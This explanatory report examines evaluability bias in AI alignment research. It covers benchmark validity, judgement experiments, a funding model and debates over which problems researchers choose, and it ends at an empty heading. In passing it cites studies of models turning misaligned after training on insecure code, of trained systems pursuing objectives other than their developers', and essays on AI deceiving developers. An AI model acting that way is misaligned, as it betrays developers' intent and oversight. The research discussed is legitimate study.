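# Evaluability Bias Toward Measurable Work in AI Alignment Research

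## What makes alignment research easy or hard to judge

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable than the people supervising them. It ranges from safety tests of commercial chatbots to theorems about idealised reasoners and essays on how a trained system might develop its own goals. The systems that alignment researchers worry about most don't exist yet, so employers, funders and conference reviewers have to judge most of this work without being able to check whether it achieves its final purpose.

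Evaluability is how easily a judge can tell good from bad on a given attribute with the evidence and time available. It varies widely across alignment research. Anyone can read a benchmark score in a minute, but experts may disagree about a philosophical argument for decades. Some alignment researchers suspect that this difference has skewed their field towards measurable output, meaning results that a judge can assess from a score, an experiment or a count of accepted papers.

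### Three kinds of research

In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorted research by how people can evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a single number. Most natural science has no such number, but people can evaluate it using experiments and mathematics, and Carlsmith thinks they have done so fairly well. In the remaining domains, such as philosophy and futurism, they can do little except think and argue.

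Empirical alignment research is work that people judge mainly by experiments on AI systems. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a 2025 experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became notably misaligned. A sceptic can repeat the training, change the data, or test what a rival explanation predicts. The result still needs interpreting, as it would in biology, but alignment researchers can inspect and alter the insides of their models and run experiments at computer speed, which neuroscientists cannot do with brains.

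Theoretical alignment research is stated in mathematics, and a proof settles whether it is correct. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues set out to formalise reasoning under logical uncertainty, in which someone accepts the axioms of arithmetic but has not had time to work out all their consequences. Such a reasoner might want to assign a probability to an unproved conjecture, and a competent mathematician can check the theorems about how a good reasoner would do this.

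Available experiments and formal proofs don't help much in judging whether conceptual alignment research is right. One of Carlsmith's examples is the 2019 analysis of "learned optimization" by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Learned optimization is the possibility that training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, and the analysis considers whether this objective might differ from the one the developers trained it on. A reader in 2019 had to judge the paper by looking for gaps in its argument and weighing objections to it.

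Carlsmith defines conceptual research entirely by how it can be evaluated, regardless of the kind of thinking that went into it. He calls Einstein's theory of relativity a giant conceptual breakthrough, but it would not count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. The classification also depends on whether tests are available by the time somebody needs to judge the work. Carlsmith notes that early proposals for AI debate, in which two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, would have been empirical research if their inventors had been able to try them immediately. A funder who had to decide before the experiments were possible faced a harder task than one who judged the same idea afterwards.

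Mathematical work is hard to place in this scheme. Carlsmith does not count work as conceptual to the extent that formal methods can evaluate it, but he includes the Garrabrant paper on his conceptual list because much of the contribution of formal alignment work lies in the formalisation itself, and no proof can establish that a definition captures the intuitive idea behind it. This is a good reason to treat theoretical research separately from the other two kinds, since a judge can be certain that a proof is correct but have almost no way to confirm that its definitions are the right ones.

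Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied to the essay that the whole division was a distraction, and proposed speaking only of a range from easy-to-verify to hard-to-verify progress. He argued that people judge ideas both by new outside evidence and by an inner sense of what is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know, and that they differ widely in how good that inner sense is. In a science like geology, those who see the answer early can keep collecting more direct evidence until the rest accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers have no such way to settle an argument, so bad ideas survive, and their holders can rise through the ranks and hire people like themselves.

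Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification ultimately matters, but he wanted to keep considering experiments and formal methods because they largely explain why some work is easier to verify. The two positions are compatible. Byrnes's range is probably better for judging single cases, since an experiment with a contested interpretation can be harder to verify than a short argument with an obvious flaw. The three kinds are more useful for predicting where a proposal will fall on that range before anyone has read it closely.

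### Correctness, achievement and relevance

A judge of alignment research has to answer three questions that are easy to confuse. Is the work correct? Did it take unusual technical skill to produce? Does it matter for alignment, meaning that knowing the result brings anyone closer to building a safe system?

HarmBench is a collection of about 400 prompts designed to draw harmful behaviour out of a language model, and a public leaderboard called HELM Safety reports one HarmBench score per model. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) used results from 81 language models to test whether that score reflects a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. If it did, a statistical model with one underlying dimension should have predicted the passes and failures about as well as a model with several. But on results held back from the fitting, the best one-dimensional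 model had an average error of 0.322 (measured by log-loss, where lower is better). A model with separate dimensions for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text reduced the error to 0.258.

The leaderboard's total is calculated correctly, but it combines prompts on different topics, so a judge cannot use it to assess one particular danger. About a quarter of the prompts concern copyright, so a developer could in principle raise the total by making a model withhold protected text, without changing how it answers a question about chemical weapons. Stewart and colleagues limit their finding to the models in that pool, and they allow that a mixed score can still rank overall safety well enough for some purposes.

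Another test, the social bias benchmark BBQ, may not measure its intended subject at all. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ resembled those from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks, which suggests that accuracy on BBQ may largely reflect how well a model reasons. BBQ is also often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. The study found weak correlations among many safety benchmarks with the same nominal subject. This could mean that some are invalid, or only that their designers had different and equally defensible ideas of the subject.

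*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the field, describes a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which the designer turns an abstract idea of safety into a set of prompts, then turns the responses into a number. Of the benchmarks in that review, 68 per cent used isolated single-turn exchanges, which is not how people use these systems where safety is at stake.

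Alignment research is harder to judge than most engineering. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, observes that nobody can safely put a very advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch what it does. Researchers have to study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then decide how well the results apply to the system they care about. Work on making AI more capable is easier to judge because researchers can usually measure the property they want directly.

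Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree about whether the output is good. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp, while deciding what the experiment implies is fuzzy. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well; most can tell whether a photograph contains a bus without being able to state the rule. The problem is fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues include among these inferring alignment from proxies and choosing which research directions to pursue, which is a grant committee's job.

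Checking a theorem's proof also leaves open whether the result is useful for alignment. Even if every proof in the Garrabrant paper is sound and mathematicians agree that the paper was hard to produce, a funder would still want to know whether its formal definition captures good reasoning under logical uncertainty, and whether anyone needs such a definition to make a real AI system safe.

Conceptual work differs in that its relevance can be easier to judge than its correctness. If Hubinger and his colleagues were right about learned optimization, their argument is fairly clearly relevant to alignment, since it describes a way for alignment to fail. But the reader cannot establish whether they were right. Carlsmith remarks that specialists in philosophy often agree about which work is of high quality while disagreeing about the answers. A judge may therefore feel more confident that an essay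 is good than that it is true.

The three kinds of work still differ in how hard they are to judge. The doubts about HarmBench and BBQ came from further measurement. A benchmark produces data that critics can use to challenge it, which an essay usually doesn't. Measurable work therefore gives a judge some evidence even about its relevance, though less than the precision of its scores suggests.

There is limited evidence on how often experts agree when they compare research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to judge pairs of AI safety proposals, had them discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only judgements that the researchers held with strong confidence. On the remaining 92 pairs, estimated agreement between humans was 77 per cent, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement in an ordinary review round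 is presumably lower, since this procedure selected for confidence. Reviewers who agree may also be wrong, because they can share a mistake.

### Evaluability bias, the streetlight effect and tractability

Evaluability bias means giving an attribute more weight than its importance warrants because it is easy to judge. The term comes from Caviola, Faulmüller and colleagues, who described it in 2014 in experiments on charitable giving. Donors cared a good deal about a charity's administrative costs and much less about how many lives it saved per dollar, which is harder to assess. In alignment research, the easy attributes would be correctness and technical achievement, and the hard one would be relevance. A reviewer who thinks relevance is important can still be biased if they let a clear answer on correctness outweigh an unclear one on relevance.

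The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where searching is easy instead of where the answer is likely to be. It is named after an old joke about a drunk who drops his keys elsewhere but looks for them under a street lamp because the light is better. Evaluability bias affects how people judge work rather than where they search, so either fault can occur without the other. A researcher with private means and no reviewers might still drift towards problems that give quick results, which is close to the charge that John Wentworth made against alignment researchers in 2024. A funder might also overrate benchmark scores while researchers keep working on whatever they like. But when judges are biased, a researcher who needs a salary has a sensible reason to stick to work that is easy to evaluate.

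A man who has lost his keys at night should sometimes look under the streetlamp first, even if the keys are probably somewhere else. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they are in the light, where he is sure to find them, and an 80 per cent chance that they are in the dark, where an hour's search would find them one time in ten. An hour in the light then has a 20 per cent chance of success, and an hour in the dark has an 8 per cent chance. He should search the dark instead if the chance that the keys are in the light is below about 9 per cent, or once he has searched the light and found nothing. Choosing between research problems involves the same trade-off, but nobody knows the probabilities, and many researchers may already be working on the problems where progress is easy to judge.

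A preference for tractable problems, those on which work has a good chance of succeeding, is not in itself a bias. Tractable problems are often easy to evaluate too, because the feedback that lets an outsider see progress also lets the researcher catch mistakes. But a problem can have an excellent metric and no solution within reach, or a researcher can solve it with a few months of hard thought and then be unable to convince anyone else.

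Carlsmith favours experiments because of what he thinks they can achieve. He expects the whole path to safe superintelligence to need more conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that experiments of the current kind are the main requirement for an earlier goal, which is to build AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best humans. Those systems could then help with the rest. A funder who shares this view and mostly pays for experiments may be mistaken, but is not showing evaluability bias.

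### Three claims

The complaint about measurable work is really three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Judges favour measurable work. Hiring decisions, grants and reviews can bear on this directly, provided that the rejected work was otherwise comparable.
- The preference exceeds what the value of the work warrants. This is the hardest to establish, since it requires an independent estimate of what the neglected work was worth, and that work is by definition hard to judge. Anyone who claims to see the bias is relying on a judgement of the very sort that other people find unreliable.
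- Researchers change their agendas in response. Here one would want to see people leave conceptual problems, or never take them up, because of what employers, funders and reviewers reward.

The growth of experimental work does not by itself prove a bias toward measurable work. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, adamShimi (2021) wrote that applied research, his term for roughly the empirical kind, far exceeded conceptual research in people, publications and prestige. Seven years earlier, by his account, the field had consisted almost entirely of one conceptual research group, and anyone who wanted to run experiments had to push against its influence. He gave several reasons for the reversal. Applied work is experimental, which bears on how easily it can be evaluated. It also belongs to machine learning, an established discipline, and uses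 skills that universities already teach. Those last two reasons could have produced much of the shift even if every judge had weighed relevance perfectly.

A shift toward measurable work does the same harm whatever its cause. In explaining why it wants to automate part of its alignment research, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that work on well-specified problems leaves researchers less time for the vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgement.

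## Experiments and a model of how judges treat hard-to-measure work

The clearest experiments on whether people favour attributes that are easy to judge used shoppers, donors and volunteers playing the role of managers, none of whom were reviewing research. But in an experiment, a psychologist can make an attribute easier to judge without changing its importance, which nobody can do in a real grant round.

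### Judging one option at a time

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were music majors with $10 to $50 to spend on a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and was like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the bigger one, but among students who saw only one, the intact dictionary drew higher offers. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. The difference in offers among students who saw only one dictionary could have been due to chance (p = 0.1), though the reversal between the two ways of judging was statistically strong.

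In his next experiment, 112 students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 KY programs in two years, and the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. Students who saw only one candidate offered more if that candidate had the higher grades. Students who saw both leaned towards the one with more experience, though not decisively. The students also rated how well they understood each attribute on a four-point scale, averaging 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for the number of programs.

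Caviola and colleagues applied the same design to charity. They told 94 Americans about one or both of two charities. The first spent $600 of every $1,000 on administration and saved five lives with the rest, while the second spent $50 on administration and saved two lives. People who saw only one charity said they would give an average of $156 to the first or $254 to the second. People who saw both said they would give $310 to the first and $102 to the second. In another experiment, with 201 participants, both charities had the same low overheads, but one saved five lives and the other saved two. People who judged only one charity said they would give $284 to the one that saved five lives or $316 to the one that saved two. The difference is not significant, so they seem to have paid almost no attention to the number of lives.

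Donors may have deliberately given some weight to overheads. When they compared a charity that saved five lives with one that saved two, they gave the better charity $358 if it spent $50 on administration but only $241 if it spent $900. The paper concludes that people partly value low overheads for their own sake, although donors might also have taken high overheads as a sign of waste or corruption. The donations were hypothetical, and the paper acknowledges that it did not show that people misstate their own values. *Does the evaluability bias hold when giving to animal charities?* (Spiteri, 2022) repeated the first experiment with charities for humans and for animals, and again found that donors gave according to cost-effectiveness when they could compare charities.

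### The extra weight of a number

Comparing options side by side does not always remove the bias. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios et al., 2024) reports 21 preregistered experiments with more than 23,000 participants, most of whom saw two options together. The researchers varied only which attribute appeared as a number and which appeared in words or as a picture.

In one experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance through the company and the other was more likely to stay. Each likelihood appeared either as a number or in words, and a key gave the exact percentage behind each verbal label ("almost certain" meant 95 per cent), so everyone had the same information. When both attributes appeared as numbers, 28 per cent of participants chose the engineer more likely to advance, and when both appeared in words, 33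 per cent did. The share rose to 44 per cent when only advancement appeared as a number, and fell to 22 per cent when only retention did.

The effect persisted when money was at stake. Chang and colleagues had 1,000 people hire a real online worker and paid them for each trivia question the worker had answered correctly. Participants saw each candidate's results on a maths game and an angles game, one as a number and the other as a partly filled bar. When the maths result was shown as a number, 66.5 per cent chose the candidate who was better at maths, compared with 54.5 per cent when the angles result was shown as a number. Maths was the better predictor of trivia performance, and people who saw the angles result as a number earned 6 per cent less.

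The researchers think numbers have this influence because they are easy to compare. In another experiment, they replaced 75/100 with the equivalent but awkward 51/68, and the effect weakened. They also measured numerical skill and comfort with numbers in a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans. People who felt more comfortable with numbers showed a larger effect, while skill made no detectable difference.

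### What carries over to expert judges

One clear protection for experts is knowing the range of values an attribute can take, as Hsee demonstrated with CD players. He asked 202 students to price one or both of two players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. Most did not know whether a distortion rating of 0.01 per cent was good, so they undervalued low distortion when they saw only one player. When he told others that ratings ran from 0.002 per cent at best to 0.012 per cent at worst, the preference reversal between separate and joint pricing disappeared. An experienced reviewer already knows the range for many attributes of research, such as what counts as a large gain on a familiar benchmark.

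The range is harder to learn for conceptual work. A reviewer may have read a hundred essays on how AI systems could come to deceive their developers and know what such essays look like, but will have learned very little about their value if nobody ever found out which were right.

Side-by-side comparison might help less with research than it did with dictionaries. Hsee thought his explanation applied best to options that differ on the same two attributes, and he treated a choice between cleaner air and a better video recorder as a different problem. A safety benchmark and an argument about learned optimization have few attributes in common, so a judge who sees them together still has little to compare.

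The results about numbers are more worrying because the effect persisted in direct comparisons and was stronger in people at ease with numbers, who are presumably common among machine-learning researchers. But the participants were not experts on what they were judging, and a specialist who knows what a benchmark leaves out may discount the score. Chang and colleagues also designed the numbers and the words to carry the same information, so it was a mistake to give the numbers more weight. However, a number attached to a research project often carries more information than a reader's impression of an argument, and a judge should then rely on it more.

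### An unbiased judge

In a simple model, a funder receives measurable and conceptual proposals. The true value of both kinds follows the same normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about one project in six is worth more than 1. The funder sees only a signal equal to the true value plus random error. The error has a standard deviation of 0.5 for measurable work and 2 for conceptual work.

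The funder should not take either signal at face value. A very high signal usually reflects both a good project and a lucky error, so the best estimate lies closer to the average. Shrinkage is a rational judge's practice of moving an estimate toward the average when the evidence is noisy. In this model the best estimate is the signal multiplied by a weight:

weight = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of the error)

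The weight is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 for measurable work and 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 for conceptual work. If a measurable proposal and a conceptual one both had a signal of 2, the measurable one would get an estimate of 1.6 and the conceptual one 0.4.

Shrinkage also bunches the estimates together. The signals for each kind of work have a variance of 1 plus the error variance, and multiplying them by the weight gives estimates whose variance equals the weight. Their standard deviation is the square root of the weight, or 0.89 for measurable work and 0.45 for conceptual work. The funder's estimates for conceptual projects are therefore closer to zero than those for measurable projects, even though the true values of both kinds of work are equally spread out.

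Now suppose the funder accepts every project with an estimated value above 1. For measurable work, that threshold is 1.12 standard deviations above the mean (1 / 0.89), so about 13 per cent of projects pass if estimates are normally distributed. For conceptual work, it is 2.24 standard deviations above the mean (1 / 0.45), and only about 1.3 per cent pass. A measurable project needs a signal of 1.25 to be accepted, while a conceptual one needs a signal of 5. A very selective funder or employer is in this position, and hiring managers who spoke to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, in 2024 and 2025 described hiring of this kind.

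If the bar is −1, because the funder only wants to screen out bad projects, the order reverses. About 99 per cent of conceptual projects pass, compared with about 87 per cent of measurable ones, because the funder is rarely confident enough to call a conceptual project bad.

The same unbiased funder therefore accepts measurable work ten times as often as conceptual work under one bar and slightly less often under the other. A low pass rate for conceptual work does not prove that the judge is biased against it.

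A funder who tried to be fair by taking all signals at face value would do worse. With a bar of 1, they would accept about 33 per cent of conceptual proposals, and those projects would have an average true value of about 0.5, half the bar.

The unbiased funder accepts about 64 per cent of measurable projects whose true value is above 1, but fewer than 5 per cent of conceptual projects that meet the same threshold. Someone whose good conceptual proposal is rejected has a real grievance, and the field loses the work, but the proposal fails because nobody could tell it from the many weaker ones that looked just as good.

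The result also depends heavily on the assumption that both kinds of work vary equally in value. Suppose that the true values of conceptual projects have a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because most essays change nothing and a few redirect the field. The weight on the signal rises to 4 / (4 + 4) = 0.5, and about 24 per cent of conceptual projects pass a bar of 1, nearly twice the rate for measurable work. Many defenders of conceptual research believe something like this. If they are right, a funder who assumes the same spread for both kinds will reject too many conceptual projects, even if they read the evidence without bias.

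### Adding a bias

Now suppose the funder shrinks both signals correctly, then subtracts another 0.5 from every conceptual estimate because the work has no measurements. This fixed penalty is evaluability bias in its simplest form. The lower weight of 0.2 already allows for the noise, so subtracting more for uncertainty counts the same uncertainty twice.

| | Measurable | Conceptual, unbiased judge | Conceptual, penalty of 0.5 |
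|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the signal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Signal needed to pass a bar of 1 | 1.25 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Share passing a bar of 1 | 13% | 1.3% | 0.04% |
| Share passing a bar of −1 | 87% | 99% | 87% |

With the high bar, the penalty cuts the pass rate for conceptual projects from about one in 80 to one in 2,500. An outsider who saw only the result would have trouble telling a harsh but fair funder from a biased one, since both accept very few projects. With the low bar, the biased funder accepts exactly the same share of both kinds of project and so looks fair. Pass rates alone therefore can't show whether a funder is biased.

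### The outcome test

Economists who study discrimination get around this with the outcome test, usually credited to Gary Becker, which looks at how accepted applicants turned out. If a bank holds one group of borrowers to a higher standard, those it only just accepted from that group should default less often than the others it only just accepted. For research, the test compares the value of measurable and conceptual projects that were only just accepted. The unbiased funder with a bar at 1 accepts borderline projects of either kind that are worth 1 on average. The funder with the penalty accepts borderline conceptual projects only if they are worth 1.5.

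The comparison has to use borderline projects. For the unbiased funder, accepted measurable projects are worth about 1.45 on average and accepted conceptual projects about 1.16, because strong evidence puts some measurable projects far above the funding threshold. Comparing these averages would wrongly suggest that the funder was too generous to conceptual work. It can even hide a real bias against conceptual work. With a penalty of 0.25 on conceptual projects, the averages are 1.45 and 1.38, so the funder still seems to favour conceptual work slightly although it holds that work to a higher standard.

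A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid, but alignment funders have no comparable record. Suppose someone reassessed the borderline projects some years later, with new errors as large as the original ones. They would need about 84 borderline projects of each kind for a true gap of 0.5 to be twice its standard error, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously. A funder with the 0.5 penalty and a bar at 1 would have to read about 210,000 conceptual proposals to accept 84, whether borderline or not. A lower bar makes the numbers more realistic, but few funders keep records of which grants they nearly refused.

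The errors in a later assessment may not be random either. Citations, reuse of code and adoption by AI companies are easier to observe for measurable work, so an assessor who relied on them could repeat the original bias and conclude that the funder had been right. A grant can also change the value of the work it funds, since a conceptual project may become useful only after other people take it up.

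### What a researcher should work on

Even an unbiased judge gives researchers a reason to avoid conceptual work. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, modelled workers whose abilities become known only gradually through their performance. No contract ties their pay to results, but each period's wage depends on how able they seem, so a worker can raise future pay through effort that nobody sees directly. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so on average they judge ability correctly. But a worker who stopped trying would seem less able than they are, so all the workers continue. Holmström concluded that such career motives can help or harm, depending on how well what is good for the worker's reputation matches what is good for the firm. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some of the mathematics without changing the results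 qualitatively.

Suppose a researcher has one measurable project and one conceptual project, and a unit of effort on either raises its true value, and therefore its signal, by one unit. The judge can't see where the effort went and keeps the weights worked out above, so the judge's estimate rises by 0.8 for effort on the measurable project and by 0.2 for effort on the conceptual one. If the researcher's reputation is the sum of the two estimates, a unit of effort on the measurable project improves it four times as much, even though the work is equally valuable.

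That ratio assumes that effort is equally productive on both projects, that the researcher cares only about reputation, and that returns to effort do not diminish. If effort were four times as productive on the conceptual project, the two would tie. A researcher who cared equally about reputation and the true value of the work would count 1.8 for measurable effort and 1.2 for conceptual effort, a much smaller ratio. Without diminishing returns, the researcher should put all effort into the measurable project. With them, some effort would go to each, though still more to the measurable one.

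The judge in this example also assesses each project separately. If they instead treated both projects as evidence of the researcher's ability, the weight on the clear signal would become about 0.76 and the weight on the noisy one about 0.05, so the measurable project would count sixteen times as much toward the researcher's reputation. An employer choosing a person is probably closer to that case than a funder choosing a project.

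*Dynamic Incentive Contracts under Parameter Uncertainty* summarizes Holmström's results as showing that workers' incentive to build a reputation is strongest before they have one and then fades towards zero. If this holds in alignment research, newcomers would have the most reason to choose measurable projects, and established researchers would be freer to choose conceptual ones.

In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied the related problem of how an employer should pay a worker who has several tasks. If the employer rewards the tasks that are easy to measure, the worker takes time away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. Holmström and Milgrom showed that when one important task is impossible to measure, the employer may do best to pay a fixed wage and not reward even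 the measurable tasks. An alignment organisation can pay its own staff this way, but it can't stop other employers from drawing conclusions from their publications when they later apply for other jobs.

In this argument, researchers tend to leave conceptual problems even if judges have no evaluability bias and weigh their evidence perfectly. Their leaving is therefore not in itself evidence that anyone judged them unfairly.

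### Searching where someone has already found something

Researchers may also crowd into areas where information is already available, even when they aren't worried about being judged. In *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) studied how information about one decent project affects the search for better ones. In one of their numerical examples, five people each choose one of five unexplored projects, then choose again after everyone learns the first round's results. Each project has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 0, a 10 per cent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 per cent chance of being worth 15. Any number of people can choose the same project, and each receives its full value.

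With no information at the start, the five spread out over all the projects and earn 3.6 each on average in the first round. In the second round, they all move to the best project anyone found, which is worth about 11 on average, so each earns 14.6 in total.

If everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth 6, a person who explores an unknown project instead gives up 2.4 in the first round (6 minus 3.6). In return they get a 20 per cent chance of finding a project worth 9 more in the second round, an expected gain of only 1.8. So nobody explores, and each person earns 12. Exploring would also have been worth 1.8 to each of the other four, but the explorer has no reason to count that. Everyone ends up worse off, even though the information was accurate and they used it rationally.

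Hoelzemann and colleagues then tested this with 180 participants, mostly students, who searched for gems under imaginary mountains in groups of five. Groups that were shown a medium-value gem at the start explored far fewer of the remaining mountains than groups that started with no information. Their chance of finding the most valuable gem fell by 56 per cent, and their total earnings fell by about 5 per cent. Revealing a low-value or a top-value gem did not cause these losses.

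The researchers also looked for the effect in four decades of work on the genetic causes of disease. A 1982 study found a moderate link between the gene APOA1 and Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and APOA1 attracted much of the later attention. Scientists did not identify the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. The early leads on Gardner syndrome, another inherited condition, were all weak. Researchers searched more widely and found its cause in 1991.

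Two diseases are too few to prove much, and scientists may settle for a moderate lead because a disease has nothing better to find. To address this, the study used the fact that geneticists tend to study a human gene earlier if mice have a counterpart, because the research is cheaper. For some diseases, the genes with mouse counterparts happened to include many of moderate value, which pushed researchers towards a moderate early discovery for reasons that had little to do with the disease itself. Diseases with a moderate discovery before 2000 were an estimated 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than diseases with only weak leads. When there was a breakthrough, it took about 2.8 years longer on average. One weakness is that the score used to identify breakthroughs partly reflects how many sources support a link, so a gene that few people study is less likely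 to score well.

Researchers studied the mouse genes early because they were easy to study, which makes them the closest parallel to measurable alignment work. But the harm came from free-riding, as each scientist preferred to build on a known lead and let others take the risk of exploring. A benchmark or training method with solid, moderate results might attract alignment researchers in the same way.

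Competition weakens this effect. When the researchers changed the game so that only one person could profit from each mountain, revealing the medium-value gem no longer reduced exploration. Similarly, among the diseases that the most scientists worked on, an early moderate discovery did not significantly reduce breakthroughs. Science usually falls between winner-take-all competition and no competition. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-on projects receive about 79 per cent as many citations as similar projects that got there first, so a researcher who follows gives up fairly little. If alignment research works the same way, better judgement of finished conceptual work would remove only part of the pull toward measurable work, because most people who explore find nothing and have no finished work to show.

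## The 2024 argument that alignment researchers choose easy problems over important ones

In December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024) that most of his field was searching under the streetlight, choosing problems because they were easy, while few people worked on the ones that might decide whether humanity survives. He had hoped that the field would settle on a shared set of methods and then progress much faster, but he concluded that it had partly settled around easy problems. He gave two explanations. One is that people who take on hard problems tend to give up or lose their funding. The other is that newcomers turn away from hard problems before any funder has judged their work. If the second is right, evaluability bias can't be the cause.

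### The premise about easy problems

Both explanations assume that most alignment researchers work on easy problems that matter little. Wentworth acknowledged this assumption and said he wasn't trying to convince anyone who doubted it. He thought answering every researcher's defence of their own work would take hundreds of pages, so he referred readers to a series of his earlier posts and to an essay by Nate Soares on how various plans avoid the hard parts of alignment.

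Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, replied that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible prioritisation of tractable problems. Theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Paul Christiano, for example, listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky's account. Most people must therefore be wrong about the core problem, and someone who insists on directly attacking what they see as the core problem may spend years on an irrelevant problem or a hopeless method. Kwa guessed that such persistence had harmed the field about as much as streetlighting.

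His argument is a good reason not to choose a problem just because it looks hard and central. But it doesn't justify working on an easy problem whose solution wouldn't help with alignment, which is how Wentworth sees most current work. In the discussion under his essay, Wentworth suggested asking whether a piece of work would still be relevant once the rest of the problem had been solved and several other things had changed in ways nobody can yet predict. He thought interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might pass this test. He said the field could plausibly handle the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expected to have. Researchers who disagree with his other verdicts can't test them by experiment, because the question is about a solution that doesn't exist yet.

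Wentworth had praised ILIAD, a 2024 conference on alignment theory, as a rare gathering of people making progress on hard problems. But Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise it, rejected his blanket dismissal of mainstream research. Oldenziel considered theory important and neglected, but he also valued interpretability and debate, and he thought that demonstrations of alarming AI behaviour had probably influenced policy far more than long conceptual essays. He conceded that in many futures where more ordinary methods succeed, theory might arrive too late or never produce results. One commenter agreed that mainstream work was valuable, but argued that theory was so neglected that an extra researcher would do more good there. That argument is easier to defend than Wentworth's premise, since it doesn't require showing that mainstream work is worthless.

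Readers also disagreed about what their colleagues were doing. One had met between 100 and 200 people in AI safety over about two years and thought the vast majority were doing comfortable, tractable work. Another thought about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good in terms of the main problem, but expected people outside their circle to be worse. The two readers may have met different people or judged the same kind of work differently.

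### Counts of researchers by agenda

McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, twice his estimate for 2022. He listed organisations one by one and gave each a single category. Adding up his figures, without three groups that had closed, gives this distribution:

| Category | Full-time equivalents | Share |
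|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly experimental | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations of AI models | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Theoretical AI safety | 4 | 1% |
| All others | 48 | 8% |

Agent foundations is the mathematical and philosophical study of idealised agents, including how they reason about logic, themselves and their decisions. Agent foundations and the Alignment Research Center, the only group that McAleese classed as theoretical, together had 12 people, or 2 per cent of the total. Agent foundations had recently lost its largest group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). McAleese counted ten technical researchers at MIRI but recorded that its technical work ended in 2024, and he listed it separately as an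 advocacy organisation.

These totals are rough. McAleese looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he called an intuitive guess for each organisation. Readers named others that he said he had never come across and would add. One reader noticed that he had also revised his figures for past years upward, and suggested that the true number in 2025 might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than his estimate. McAleese replied that the revision came partly from his new assumption that every organisation had always been its current size.

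The method probably misses more conceptual researchers than experimental ones. Someone working alone on an unsolved problem has no staff page and may have published nothing, although McAleese gave a few individuals their own entries. Assigning each organisation a single category also undercounts theory. All 40 people he counted at Anthropic appear under interpretability, as do the ten at Timaeus and Simplex combined, two small groups whose work draws heavily on mathematical theory. Counting those ten under theory instead would raise its share to nearly 4 per cent.

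Corrections of that size would still leave experimental work far ahead, so the count supports the claim that few people do theory. It doesn't show that the others are avoiding important problems, especially as Wentworth makes an exception for interpretability, which a fifth of them work on.

A headcount also can't explain why so few people work on agent foundations. It leaves out people who were denied grants and people who considered the subject but chose another. MIRI's exit alone removed more than half of the agent-foundations researchers in McAleese's data. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on agent foundations, thought that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any similar approach must be doomed. According to another commenter, BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, had dropped its agent-foundations module. Either that discouragement or the loss of the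 module could have reduced the number of newcomers, even if no funder preferred measurable work.

### Alice, Bob and their funders

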